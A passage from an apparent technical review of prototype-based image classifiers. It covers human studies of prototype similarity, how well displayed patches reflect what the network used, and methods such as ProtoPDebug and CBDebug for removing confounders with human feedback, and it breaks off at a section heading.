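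The standard for a match was not especially strict. The instructions asked whether the marked regions were conceptually close, and gave a cat's face and a cat's paws as an example of a bad match. People who followed the instructions would not have rejected two heads over a slight difference in colour.

Later networks have not clearly improved on ProtoPNet. TesNet scored 2.6 points higher, but with roughly 570 judged matches per method, that difference could easily be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to choose between two pairs. ProtoPNet and TesNet split their comparisons almost evenly, and ProtoPNet won most of its comparisons with each of the others.

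The study did not include random pairs of patches, which would have shown how many matches people accept by chance, or pairs that a person had picked as showing the same part. If people accepted only 70% of the hand-picked pairs, for example, 40% would look less bad. The numbers are therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for measuring the gap between the network's judgments of similarity and people's.

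Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, showed 120 people a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and asked which region the prototype corresponded to. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 60% of the time with PIP-Net, a later prototype network that learns to give a patch and an altered copy of it the same prototype. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, the team's own method for finding parts without class labels. With CFM, which links its concepts to words, they were right 53% of the time.

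These results are more encouraging than Davoodi's, since people evidently understood a good deal about what the prototypes stood for, but the task is also easier. Someone who sees a wheel and has to choose between a wheel, a door, a window and a headlight will get the answer right even if the two wheels look quite different. Participants also could not answer that none of the regions fit. The study did not include ProtoPNet.

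Most papers on new prototype networks skip studies with people because of the effort. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) calls human judgement the ideal test of whether prototypes resemble the image, but for practical reasons it uses two automatic measures, LPIPS and DISTS. Both compare images using the features of a trained network. Their scores tend to follow human judgements, but using them means checking one network's similarity scores against another's.

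### What the gap does to a person judging a prediction

People use similarity when deciding whether to accept a prediction. In HIVE's agreement task with ProtoPNet, participants rated the matches behind predictions they accepted 2.9 on average and those behind predictions they rejected 2.0. For ProtoTree, the ratings were 2.4 and 2.0. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood how the models reach their predictions, which seems fair. Because participants followed the rule "this looks like that", the quality of their answers was limited by the quality of the rule.

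The gap between the network's measure of similarity and human judgement can lead people to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Suppose the network correctly identifies a clay-coloured sparrow, but the prototype with the highest score is a head and the matching region is a patch of breast feathers. A careful person will reject the correct answer. Now suppose the network mistakes a Brewer's sparrow for a clay-coloured one because of something in the feathers that nobody can see. If the display happens to pair two small brown heads, the same person will accept the error. HIVE's participants often made both kinds of mistake with ProtoPNet.

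Many wrong predictions involve species that do look alike. In these cases, patches that the network rates as similar also look similar to people, and both the network and the person get the species wrong. The gap between network and human similarity judgments therefore does not explain all the errors.

A person who judged similarity exactly as the network does could predict its decisions on new photographs very well, but would not be much better at catching its errors. They would find the matches behind an error exactly as convincing as the scores suggest, so they would catch only the errors that a low score already reveals. To catch others, a person has to notice a difference that the scores don't reflect. The requirement that Hoffmann and colleagues set therefore suits forward prediction better than the agreement task.

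People's disagreements with the network are most useful for judging predictions if they fall mainly on the wrong ones. Davoodi and colleagues do not report acceptance rates separately for correct and wrong predictions, so we can't tell from their data whether they do. But a network that is right 80% of the time can't have a 60% rejection rate unless people also reject many of the matches behind correct predictions. If people rejected 55% of the matches behind correct predictions and 75% of those behind wrong ones, the overall rate would be 59%, and a match that looks bad would raise the chance that the prediction is wrong from 20% to only about 25%. Several bad matches would be stronger evidence, but matches in the same photograph probably tend to go wrong together, which would limit how much each one adds.

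A person who sees a head paired with a breast also can't tell whether the network responded to the breast or the software marked the wrong part of the picture.

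## Do the displayed patches show what the network used, and can the gap be narrowed?

The box that a prototype network draws on a photograph is only a rough guide to what the network used. It marks where the similarity score was highest, but that score can depend on pixels well outside the box. Even a well-placed box doesn't show which property of the patch mattered. Researchers have proposed fixes for both problems, and two have helped people in user studies. Showing several patches per prototype made decisions easier to follow, and making the parts more consistent made them easier to recognise. There is no good evidence yet that any of the fixes helps people catch wrong predictions.

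### Why the box can mislead

Each of the 49 cells in ProtoPNet's last grid lines up with a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but its vector depends on a much larger area. A 3 by 3 filter combines each position with its neighbours, so a value depends on 5 by 5 pixels after two such layers and 7 by 7 after three. Each time the grid halves in size, later layers reach twice as far. In a ResNet-34, the area is 899 pixels across, about four times the width of the photograph. Every pixel can therefore affect every cell, although nearby pixels usually have the most influence.

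ProtoPNet's software doesn't account for this when it draws the box. It enlarges the 7 by 7 map of scores by blending neighbouring values, so the smooth heatmap contains no more detail than the original 49 numbers. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a public image collection in which 15–20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. The heatmap of one horse prototype covers a picture's lower left corner, which contains both grass and a watermark, so a viewer can't tell which of the two the network responded to.

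### How much the rest of the picture matters

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the box affect a prototype's score. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew its box. An algorithm then altered only the pixels outside the box to lower that score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would not change.

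They recorded three effects. The change in location is 1 minus the area that the old and new boxes share, divided by the area that the two cover together. The change in activation is the percentage by which the similarity score falls. The change in rank is the number of additional prototypes from wrong classes that now score higher than the original one. The averages for networks built on a ResNet-34 were:

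| Network | Change in location | Fall in similarity score | Change in rank | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

For ProtoPNet, a typical score of 4.0 would fall to about 3.1 without any change to the pixels in the box. The box moved, but the old and new boxes still shared about three quarters of their combined area.

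The size of the image area that each cell depends on seems to be part of the cause. When Sacha and colleagues built ProtoPNet on a VGG-16, whose cells depend on an area roughly 200 pixels across, the score fell by only 7.0% and the change in rank was 1.2. TesNet's good result probably comes instead from comparing vectors by projecting one onto the other rather than measuring the distance between them. Its advantage remained after the researchers removed its special training losses.

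All these figures are close to worst cases, because the algorithm searches for the most damaging change. It may also alter pixels by more than the 8 levels out of 255 that Hoffmann and colleagues allowed in their attack. The benchmark therefore shows that the surroundings can affect a score, but gives little indication of how much they affect it in an ordinary photograph.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use. They painted over the region an explanation highlighted and measured how much of the evidence remained. For a ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer, 83.7% of the evidence remained after they replaced the region with a plain colour. When they instead kept that region and painted over the others, the evidence changed by 49.0%.

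When the network then encoded each region without access to the rest of the image, its accuracy on CUB fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. The network had never processed isolated regions in training, which could explain some of the loss, but retraining raised accuracy only to 54.3%. Transformers mix information across the whole image by design, so a convolutional ProtoPNet may well depend less on a region's surroundings.

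### A sticker that the heatmaps missed

This matters for debugging because a confounder can influence a prototype whose heatmap doesn't highlight it. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet to sort traffic signs into five groups, after adding a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every training image of a stop sign. The network recognised all test stop signs that had the square but only 6.5% of those without it.

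The network clearly relied on the square, but none of the heatmaps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted it. Two seemed to cover part of it. When the researchers deleted those two prototypes, accuracy on signs with the square dropped from 100% to 21.6%. But when they refitted the class weights of the remaining prototypes, that accuracy rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on signs without the square stayed at 38.2%. The other eight prototypes must also have carried information about the square.

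In another experiment, the researchers put the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelled those images as speed limits. This time the heatmaps pointed to a single speed-limit prototype, so anyone debugging the network would have deleted it and expected the fault to disappear. Deleting it raised accuracy on stop signs with the square only from 1.0% to 6.5%, and refitting lowered it to 2.5%.

A third result is less convincing. When half of the training stop signs had the square, deleting two suspicious prototypes left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. Gautam's team takes this as further evidence that the heatmaps mislead. However, the network also recognised 94.6% of signs without a square, so accuracy would have stayed high even if the deletion had completely removed the square's influence.

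A confounder has to act through the prototypes, as Bontempelli and colleagues said. But the traffic signs show that someone can inspect every prototype and still miss it, or find one affected prototype and wrongly conclude that the others are clean.

To make the square visible, Gautam and colleagues developed Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back to the pixels. It starts with the score of the best-matching cell and divides it among the numbers in that cell's vector. Leaving out tiny constants, the share of number c is

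share_c = (1/d_c) / Σ(1/d_k)

where d_c is the squared difference between the cell and the prototype for that number, and the sum runs over all the numbers in the vector. If there were only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.09, the first would get 90% of the score and the second 10%. PRP then goes back through the network layer by layer and divides each share among the earlier values that contributed positively to it.

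On the horse picture, the PRP map concentrates on the watermark's letters. When half of the training stop signs had the square, the maps show all ten stop-sign prototypes responding to it, to varying degrees.

The researchers also tested the maps automatically by copying the pixels of a stop sign into a random image, starting with those a map ranked most relevant. Similarity scores rose faster with PRP's ranking than with the ranking from ProtoPNet's heatmaps, so PRP is better at finding the pixels that matter. They did not test whether people find faults more easily with PRP.

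PRP also loses some of the appeal of a prototype network, because it explains the similarity score post hoc. The user again has to trust a second procedure, which Rudin hoped to avoid. Like Grad-CAM, PRP shows where the network responded but not what it responded to.

A more practical use may be to clean the training data. A clustering algorithm can sort images by their PRP maps into those with the square and those without. In three experiments, the most reliable algorithm Gautam's team tried sorted 97% to 99% of the images correctly. A person doesn't have to interpret thousands of maps this way, but still has to recognise which group is faulty.

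### Keeping the evidence inside the box

PRP gives a better map of what the network used, but the network still mixes information from different parts of the image. Other researchers change the network itself so that a simple box is more accurate.

Sacha and colleagues do this with two changes to training. First, they cover up to six random rectangles with gray or noise in half the training images, which discourages the network from depending on distant details. Second, they run each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's region blacked out, and penalise any difference between the two maps of similarity scores.

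Random covering alone cut the fall in ProtoPNet's similarity score from 23.7% to 5.0% and the change in rank from 13.5 to 1.8. It also raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%, so there is little reason to leave it out. Adding a strong penalty cut the fall in score to 1.7%, but accuracy dropped to 76.5% and the extra pass made training about 40% slower. For ProtoPool, the two changes together reduced the location figure only slightly, from 31.8% to 30.0%. All of these results come from automatic tests, not human studies.

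Tomczyk and colleagues go further with isolated part graphs. Their classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into six parts without using part labels and encodes each part using only that part's pixels. It also encodes each pair of parts, because some species differ in how their parts go together. It then compares every part and every pair with prototypes for each class, and the class score is exactly the sum of these comparisons. The share of the score that the explanation credits to a wing therefore comes from the wing's own pixels.

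In automatic tests, the contribution that the explanation gave each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effect of removing that part, compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet and 0.34 for the best competitor. When the researchers replaced one bird's part with the same part from another species, the scores of the other parts hardly changed. Isolation lowered accuracy on CUB by only 0.7 points, from 92.6% to 91.9%.

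The classifier also ignores everything outside an automatically generated outline of the bird. This should rule out most background confounders, but not cues on the bird itself, such as the JPEG compression traces in the experiment by Hoffmann's team.

### Finding out what a patch means

Nauta and colleagues try to identify which property of a patch produced the match. They make five altered copies of a photograph, each with one property weakened or distorted: hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. The importance of a property is the original similarity score minus the altered copy's score at the same place. If a match scores 4.0 on the original photograph, 2.5 after a change of hue and 3.9 after a change of shape, hue has an importance of 1.5 and shape only 0.1. They set the strength of the five changes so that each moves the network's vectors by the same amount on average, which makes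 the importance scores roughly comparable.

To describe a prototype in general, they average these values over the training photographs, giving more weight to photographs that match the prototype well. Without this weighting, the many photographs that lack the relevant part would pull every value towards zero.

One prototype shows red webbed feet. The network relies mainly on the colour, though most people would probably guess that the webbing matters. Another shows a red eye, but the network responds to the light and dark stripes around it, so birds with dark eyes also match well. In debugging, results like these could reveal that a sensible-looking patch matches for a bad reason, but only if the reason is one of the five properties.

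Nauta and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, arguing that people cannot say what a network considers important. They are right, but a study could ask people to predict how the network would score an altered photograph, with and without seeing the importance values. The paper's statistical check is also doubtful. It reports no significant difference between importance values from the training and test photographs, but its p-values are far below 0.001, which would normally indicate a significant difference.

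Another approach is to show several training patches for the same prototype, as *ProtoConcepts*, the modified ProtoPNet from *This Looks Like Those*, does. Someone who saw only one patch of a hummingbird's red throat would naturally assume that the prototype means "red throat". With several patches, some of the throats are gray, which suggests that the prototype covers the head and its transition to the body more broadly.

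ProtoConcepts turns each prototype from a point into a ball with a centre and a radius r. If d² is the squared distance from a patch to the centre, the similarity score is the smaller of

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

The second value caps the score. With r = 0.5, patches at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4 both score about 1.10, whereas ProtoPNet would give them 2.40 and 1.25. Since all training patches inside the ball get the same score, the software can display any of them as the prototype, and no projection is necessary. Training keeps the balls small because a large one could contain patches with little in common. Accuracy is close to ProtoPNet's, at 77.9% compared with 78.0% on one set of convolutional layers and 80.7% compared with 80.1% on another.

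Several patches help only if they have something visible in common. PIP-Net therefore trains its prototypes to be consistent. In its first stage, which uses no class labels, it processes two altered copies of each photograph. At each cell, it converts the numbers in the vector into weights that add up to 1, one weight per prototype. Training then increases the product

agreement = Σ (weight in copy 1) · (weight in copy 2)

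If both copies give two prototypes weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the agreement is 0.82, but it falls to 0.18 if the second copy reverses them. Another term in the loss keeps the network from assigning every patch to the same prototype. A second stage uses the labels to connect prototypes to classes.

This teaches the network to match a wheel to an altered picture of the same wheel, but not necessarily to the wheels of other cars. The second stage may also undo some of the benefit. Pardyl and colleagues built PIP-Net on a fixed vision transformer and measured how reliably a prototype covers the same part from image to image. The score fell from 10.2 out of 100 after the first stage to 6.4 after the second.

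YoursProtoP, a method from 2025, lets users split an inconsistent prototype in two. Someone who finds that one prototype marks heads in some photographs and wings in others could separate them. But a confounder such as the blue square on the auklets looks the same every time it appears, so users have no reason to split a prototype that marks it.

Pardyl and colleagues' method, DisParQ, scored 16.3 on the same measure. It keeps a large vision transformer unchanged and learns 1,024 part prototypes on top of it, without class labels. For each image, it selects 16 prototypes and assigns every location to exactly one of them. A short code for each selected prototype records the part's appearance, such as the type of wheel. The classifier receives only what a decoder can reconstruct from this description, yet its accuracy on ImageNet is 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for the transformer alone.

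DisParQ's prototypes are tidy, but they rest on transformer features that may already contain information from elsewhere in the image. Tomczyk's team found such leakage in other transformers, and it could affect DisParQ too, although they did not test this. Pardyl's team also warns that visually coherent concepts can still encode false cues.

### Which repairs help people?

The ProtoConcepts user study is the best evidence that a repair helps people follow a decision. Participants correctly picked which of two classes the network had chosen 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts, compared with 51.5% with ProtoPNet. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but with only 49 people in each group, the true gain could be from about 3 to 18 points.

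It is less clear which skill improved. The text of *This Looks Like Those* says participants were asked to pick the class the network predicted, but a caption says they were asked to pick the correct class. These are the same only when the network is right. The two groups also saw explanations from separately trained networks, so the additional patches may not have caused the gain. A third group that saw one patch from each ProtoConcepts ball would test this.

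DisParQ has good evidence for a narrower benefit. Its study, with 120 participants, compared its prototypes with those of PIP-Net and CFM. The researchers displayed all the prototypes in the same way and hid which method each came from, so differences in layout can't explain the results. Participants matched DisParQ's prototypes to new images more accurately than those of the other two methods. They also rated how consistently the patches of a prototype showed the same feature, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave DisParQ significantly higher ratings than both of the others. These results show that people can recognise what the prototypes depict, which is useful for inspecting a network, but participants did not have to judge or predict any of the network's decisions.

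Of these human studies, only this one includes PIP-Net. It does not compare PIP-Net with ProtoPNet, so it cannot show whether PIP-Net's training makes its prototypes easier to recognise.

The pilot with 33 people gives little sign that isolated part graphs help. In the distinction task, participants picked the true class 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM and 39.4% with ProtoViT, and IsoPartFormer's lead over either method is not close to significant. They guessed the network's choice 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer and 46.5% with ProtoViT, but with 99 answers per method, a five-point gap could easily be chance. In the agreement task, IsoPartFormer scored below Grad-CAM.

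This is not very surprising, since an accurate explanation of why a network confused two lookalike species will itself look convincing. Accurate explanations should help more with finding confounders, because the user then needs to know what the network relied on, but none of these user studies tested that. The traffic-sign network would be a good first test. One group could look for the fault with ProtoPNet's heatmaps and another with PRP maps, and the researchers would already know that the right answer is the yellow square.

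## How can people's feedback retrain a network away from a confounded prototype?

People can point out what a network should not rely on, and researchers can then retrain the network with a penalty for relying on it. The feedback can cover pixels in individual images or whole prototypes. ProtoPDebug, which uses feedback on prototypes, needed only one correction per planted fault in its designers' experiments. Laypeople could supply the feedback for natural backgrounds. But when another team tried ProtoPDebug on a different prototype network, it brought no improvement.

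### Marking pixels in an ordinary network

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a training loss that penalises wrong reasons as well as wrong answers. An annotator supplies a mask A for an image, with the value 1 at every pixel that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss for one image is

cross-entropy + λ · Σ (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ log ŷ_k)²

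where x_d is the value of pixel d and ŷ_k is the predicted probability of class k. The outer sum runs over the pixels and the inner one over the classes. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when the pixel changes slightly. A marked pixel with a derivative of 0.5 adds 0.25λ to the loss, while an unmarked pixel adds nothing, so training makes the output less sensitive to the marked pixels.

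Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large derivatives at the relevant pixels instead. They decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those derivatives should be, and they are often close to zero for a confident prediction.

They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. In the training images, each digit had its own shade of square (a brightness of 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7, for example), but in the test images the shade was random. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images and only 55% on the test images. With the squares masked in all the training images, it scored about 96% on the test images, the same as it achieves on ordinary digits.

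Masks were easy to make here because the researchers had placed the squares themselves. In a simpler experiment with 5-by-5-pixel images, they needed masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, to switch a network from one rule to another. When they put some masked images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

The penalty's weight λ is harder to choose than most settings. Researchers usually keep the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out images, but those images may contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the two parts of the loss about equally large.

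Annotators can also save time by drawing boxes. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained networks to increase the share of a heatmap's positive values that falls inside a box around the object. In one test, every waterbird in the training images appeared on water and every landbird on land. With boxes on just 1% of those images, accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is still not much better than guessing between the two classes. This test also used a B-cos network, whose heatmaps show each pixel's actual contribution to the class score and are easier to correct than other heatmaps. In another test, on everyday objects, boxes up to 50% too large worked almost as well as accurate ones, so annotators may not need to draw them precisely.

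### Marking pixels for a prototype network

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) applied pixel-level correction to ProtoPNet in *IAIA-BL*. Their network classifies the edge of a breast mass on a mammogram as clearly defined, indistinct or spiky, which helps predict whether the mass is malignant. An ordinary ProtoPNet had seemed to do this well, but it was using medically irrelevant parts of the image.

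IAIA-BL adds a penalty to ProtoPNet's loss. For each annotated image, the penalty is

Σ ‖m ⊙ heatmap of p‖ + Σ ‖similarity map of q‖

where p runs over the prototypes of the correct class and q over those of the other classes. The mask m is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 at relevant ones, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a heatmap has four pixels with values of 3, 1, 0 and 2, and the last two are irrelevant. A prototype of the correct class then adds only 2 to the penalty. A prototype of another class would add about 3.7 for the same four values, because it should not respond to this image at all.

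A radiologist marked the relevant parts of each mass's edge on only 30 images. For the other training images, Barnett and colleagues used rectangles that radiologists had drawn around the masses, and penalised the network's responses outside them.

They then measured activation precision, which is the share of the most strongly highlighted 5% of pixels that lies in the relevant region:

| Relevant region | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Grad-CAM on an ordinary network |
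|---|---|---|---|
| The mass | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| The marked parts of its edge | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

IAIA-BL classified the 78 test images about as well as the ordinary network did, so the correction seems not to have reduced accuracy much. But training directly penalises highlights outside the relevant region, so the gain in activation precision is weaker evidence than it looks. IAIA-BL also differs from ProtoPNet in averaging the top 5% of a prototype's scores instead of taking the highest. The traffic signs with yellow squares showed that a heatmap can miss part of what a prototype responds to, so a prototype could avoid most of the penalty and still use information from outside the mass.

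### Marking prototypes with ProtoPDebug

A pixel mask applies to only one image, so masking the sky in one photograph does not show where the sky is in the next. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore designed ProtoPDebug to collect feedback on prototypes, because a confounder such as a blue square is irrelevant in every photograph that contains it.

Deleting the faulty prototype and continuing training may not fix the network, because nothing stops another prototype from learning the same cue. The class may also have no good prototype left. In one of the team's networks, both prototypes of a class had learned the same coloured square. When the researchers added a loss to make the prototypes of a class differ, one still learned the square and the other learned something useless for classification.

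ProtoPDebug instead keeps the prototypes and trains them to move away from the confounder:

1. For each prototype, the software finds the training images that match it best (five for birds, ten for X-rays) and highlights the matching patches.
2. A reviewer decides whether to forbid each patch, skip it or remember it as a good example.
3. The convolutional layers turn a cut-out of each forbidden patch into a vector. This vector joins a forbidden set, either for one class or for all of them. Patches to remember go into a separate set.
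4. The network trains further, with penalties based on the two sets.
5. The reviewer inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until no confounder turns up.

The paper describes giving feedback as only clicking, but in the code Bontempelli and colleagues released, the reviewer also has to crop the selected patches by hand between rounds.

The penalties use ProtoPNet's own similarity score, written here as act:

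forgetting loss = (1/v) · Σ max act(p, f)

remembering loss = −(1/v) · Σ min act(p, r)

Both sums run over the v classes. For each class, the maximum covers every pairing of one of its prototypes p with a forbidden patch f, and the minimum covers every pairing with a patch r to remember. Minimising the forgetting loss weakens the strongest match to a forbidden patch, and minimising the remembering loss strengthens the weakest match to a patch to remember. The software multiplies each loss by a weight and adds both to ProtoPNet's usual loss.

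Suppose a prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1 from a forbidden patch. Its similarity score is log(1.1 / 0.1), or about 2.40. If training pushes it to a squared distance of 4.0, the score falls to log(5 / 4), or about 0.22. With five classes and no other forbidden patches, the forgetting loss falls from 0.48 to 0.04. Bontempelli and colleagues weighted this loss by 100 in the bird experiments, so the penalty drops from about 48 to 4.5. A network that guesses evenly among five species has a cross-entropy of only 1.6, so at first, moving the prototype away reduces the total loss far more than better predictions could.

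The researchers also froze the pre-trained convolutional layers during training so that the correction would mainly affect the prototypes. They switched off projection, which replaces each prototype with the vector of a real patch, because it tended to pull prototypes towards the confounders. This weakens part of ProtoPNet's claim to transparency, since the patches it displays are then only the closest matches to a prototype, not the prototype itself.

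### One correction per coloured square

The first experiment used five bird species from CUB. Bontempelli and colleagues added a coloured square at a random position in every training photograph of three of them, using a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares.

They measured performance with F1, which combines precision P (the share of photographs assigned to a species that really show it) and recall R (the share of a species' photographs that the network finds):

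F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An ordinary ProtoPNet learned the squares and did much worse on the test photographs than one trained on clean photographs. With three corrections, one example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched the network trained on clean photographs. With masks for three photographs, IAIA-BL did no better than the uncorrected ProtoPNet. More masks helped, but even with masks on every training photograph, it did not match the network trained on clean photographs.

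This is strong evidence that feedback on a prototype can replace much pixel-level work when the confounder always looks the same. A coloured square is the ideal case, because one example represents the others almost perfectly. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to IAIA-BL. The researchers tried four weights for its penalty and kept the one that did best on the test photographs. That was the smallest of the four, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

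The experiment doesn't show that people can find such a fault, because the researchers supplied the corrections before training began. ProtoPDebug also sometimes learned to rely on water, a natural confounder that nobody had forbidden.

### Laypeople and natural backgrounds

The second experiment used unaltered training photographs and feedback from laypeople. To find species for which the background matters, Bontempelli and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on whole photographs and another on birds with the background removed. They tested both on photographs with the backgrounds swapped between species. They kept the 20 species with the largest difference in F1 and collected feedback on the five worst affected. Feedback would therefore probably help less with an average species.

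Ten new participants from Prolific reviewed the patches in each round. They saw a photograph with a highlighted patch and said whether the patch covered some part of the bird or "exclusively (or very nearly so) the background". If at least 80% of them chose the background, the patch counted as a confounder. They took 6 seconds per image on average, and their agreement was 96%.

| Round | Patches on the background | Patches on the bird | Less than 80% agreement |
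|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

In the first round, some prototypes matched branches or sky. Retraining mostly removed these, but a prototype for the black-footed albatross then matched the sea. One round of inspection is not enough because the forgetting loss penalises only the patches people have marked, so the network can switch to another cue that also correlates with the species.

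After two rounds of corrections, participants accepted all the prototypes. But a prototype passed if its best-matching image showed no confounder, and three background patches remained among the other images.

The results for the five species were:

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision of the two prototypes before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
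| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |

Mean F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69, with about four fifths of the gain coming from the flycatcher and the violetear. Bontempelli and colleagues report that mean activation precision, in a version that gives more weight to strongly highlighted pixels, rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The 0.68 seems to cover only the first prototype of each species. All ten prototypes averaged 0.72, so the improvement is a little smaller than reported but still large.

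The seaside sparrow's prototypes moved from the background to the bird, but the F1 score for that class barely changed. A prototype can lie on the bird and still be bad at distinguishing between sparrow species.

The table has no error bars, so it is hard to know how much the results of another session would differ. In the first version of the paper, which had no lay participants, Bontempelli and colleagues reported a mean F1 of 0.62 after debugging and an activation precision of 0.88.

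### Why the laypeople did so well

ProtoPDebug's participants had to judge whether a patch lay on a bird, which is much easier than judging whether a prediction was correct, as HIVE's participants did. Anyone can do this without knowing the species or comparing patches, so the difference between how the network and people judge similarity matters less here. A bonus for agreeing with other participants may also have contributed slightly to the high agreement.

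But the question works only because the researchers had already decided what kind of fault to look for. It can't reveal a confounder on the bird itself, or one that people can't see, such as traces of JPEG compression. Small confounders could also be missed, because the researchers discarded patches smaller than 200 pixels (about 14 by 14) as too hard to spot. And someone has to judge whether a background is irrelevant, since the water might help a network that will only ever see albatrosses at sea.

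The work also grows with the number of prototypes. The five species had ten prototypes in total, and participants saw an average of 83 patches per round. At that rate, one person would need about 28 hours to complete one round for the 2,000 prototypes of a standard ProtoPNet for CUB.

### Chest X-rays

In the third experiment, the network had to distinguish chest X-rays of people with COVID-19 from X-rays with no sign of disease. Earlier researchers had shown that a classifier trained on these images relied on annotations and differences in how hospitals took them. The training set had 250 positive and 7,390 negative images, and the test images came from other collections.

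Bontempelli and colleagues gave the feedback themselves. They marked only obvious faults, such as prototypes that matched an arm, an elbow or the area outside the body, and left finer judgements about the lungs to future work with experts. F1 rose from 0.26 before the corrections to 0.54 in the fourth round.

The score doubled from a very low start. If it is an average over the two classes, a network that labeled every test image positive would score about 0.26, and one that labeled every image negative about 0.40. The uncorrected ProtoPNet predicted COVID-19 too often, so it may have learned almost nothing that carried over to the new images. The corrected network probably learned something useful, but its score of 0.54 is far too low for clinical use.

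The remembering loss helped in this experiment, although the researchers had switched it off for the birds. When they repeated the last two rounds without it, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth. When confounders are everywhere, forbidding them may leave the network with little to use unless someone also points out what it should keep.

### When retraining brings the fault back

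ProtoPDebug changes the loss but leaves the training images as they are, so the confounder still predicts the label in every further round. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested whether this lets the fault return. They used PIP-Net on two datasets with known false cues: Waterbirds, in which the background tends to go with the type of bird, and MetaShift. Six people each looked through the prototypes and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the task. The researchers then retrained the network in several ways and measured its accuracy on whichever group of images it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land:

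| Treatment | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Remove the marked prototypes | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Remove them, then retrain as usual | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Ordinary retraining appears to have undone part of the benefit of removal, and ProtoPDebug did not help at all. The differences between the first four rows are small compared with the variation between sessions, so their order means little. But if ProtoPDebug had worked as well here as it did on the coloured squares, it would have shown a clear gain. One possible reason for the failure is that water and land vary much more than a coloured square, so a limited set of forbidden patches may not cover them. Another is that Enouen and Galhotra retrained the whole network, while Bontempelli's team froze the convolutional layers. Donnelly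 and colleagues also found that 6.3% of prototypes were still confounded after ProtoPDebug, compared with 0.5% for Proto-RSet, their method that avoids retraining.

CBDebug, which Enouen and Galhotra designed, uses the same feedback to change the training data. It first records how strongly each training image activates the marked prototypes. It then shuffles the labels among the images, which breaks any link between label and background, and trains a small classifier to tell shuffled pairs of label and activation from real ones. If η is the estimated probability that an image's pair comes from the shuffled data, the image gets the weight

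u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on water is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A waterbird on land is more typical of the shuffled data, so η might be 0.8 and the weight 4, which would make it count 16 times as much in retraining. CBDebug also pastes patches from the marked prototypes into images with low weights, without changing the label. For example, it might paste a piece of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water. The background then predicts the species less reliably, so the network is less likely to learn it again.

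This approach still needs some training images that break the pattern. If every auklet has a blue square and no other bird does, there are no auklets without a square to weight more heavily, so only the pasted patches can help. CBDebug also treats a marked prototype as irrelevant to every class, whereas ProtoPDebug lets a reviewer forbid snow as evidence for "wolf" but keep it as evidence for "winter".

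## Can a prototype be removed without retraining, and does the fault go with it?

Anyone who can edit the network can remove a prototype without retraining by setting its weight to zero. This also removes the fault only if no other prototype responds to the same cue. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, switching off 43 prototypes eliminated nearly all the influence of a false cue, but software rather than people had picked the prototypes. In a study using bird images, 31 laypeople removed prototypes that had learned coloured squares. They finished in about half an hour, but the researchers didn't test whether the squares still affected the predictions.

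### Setting a weight to zero

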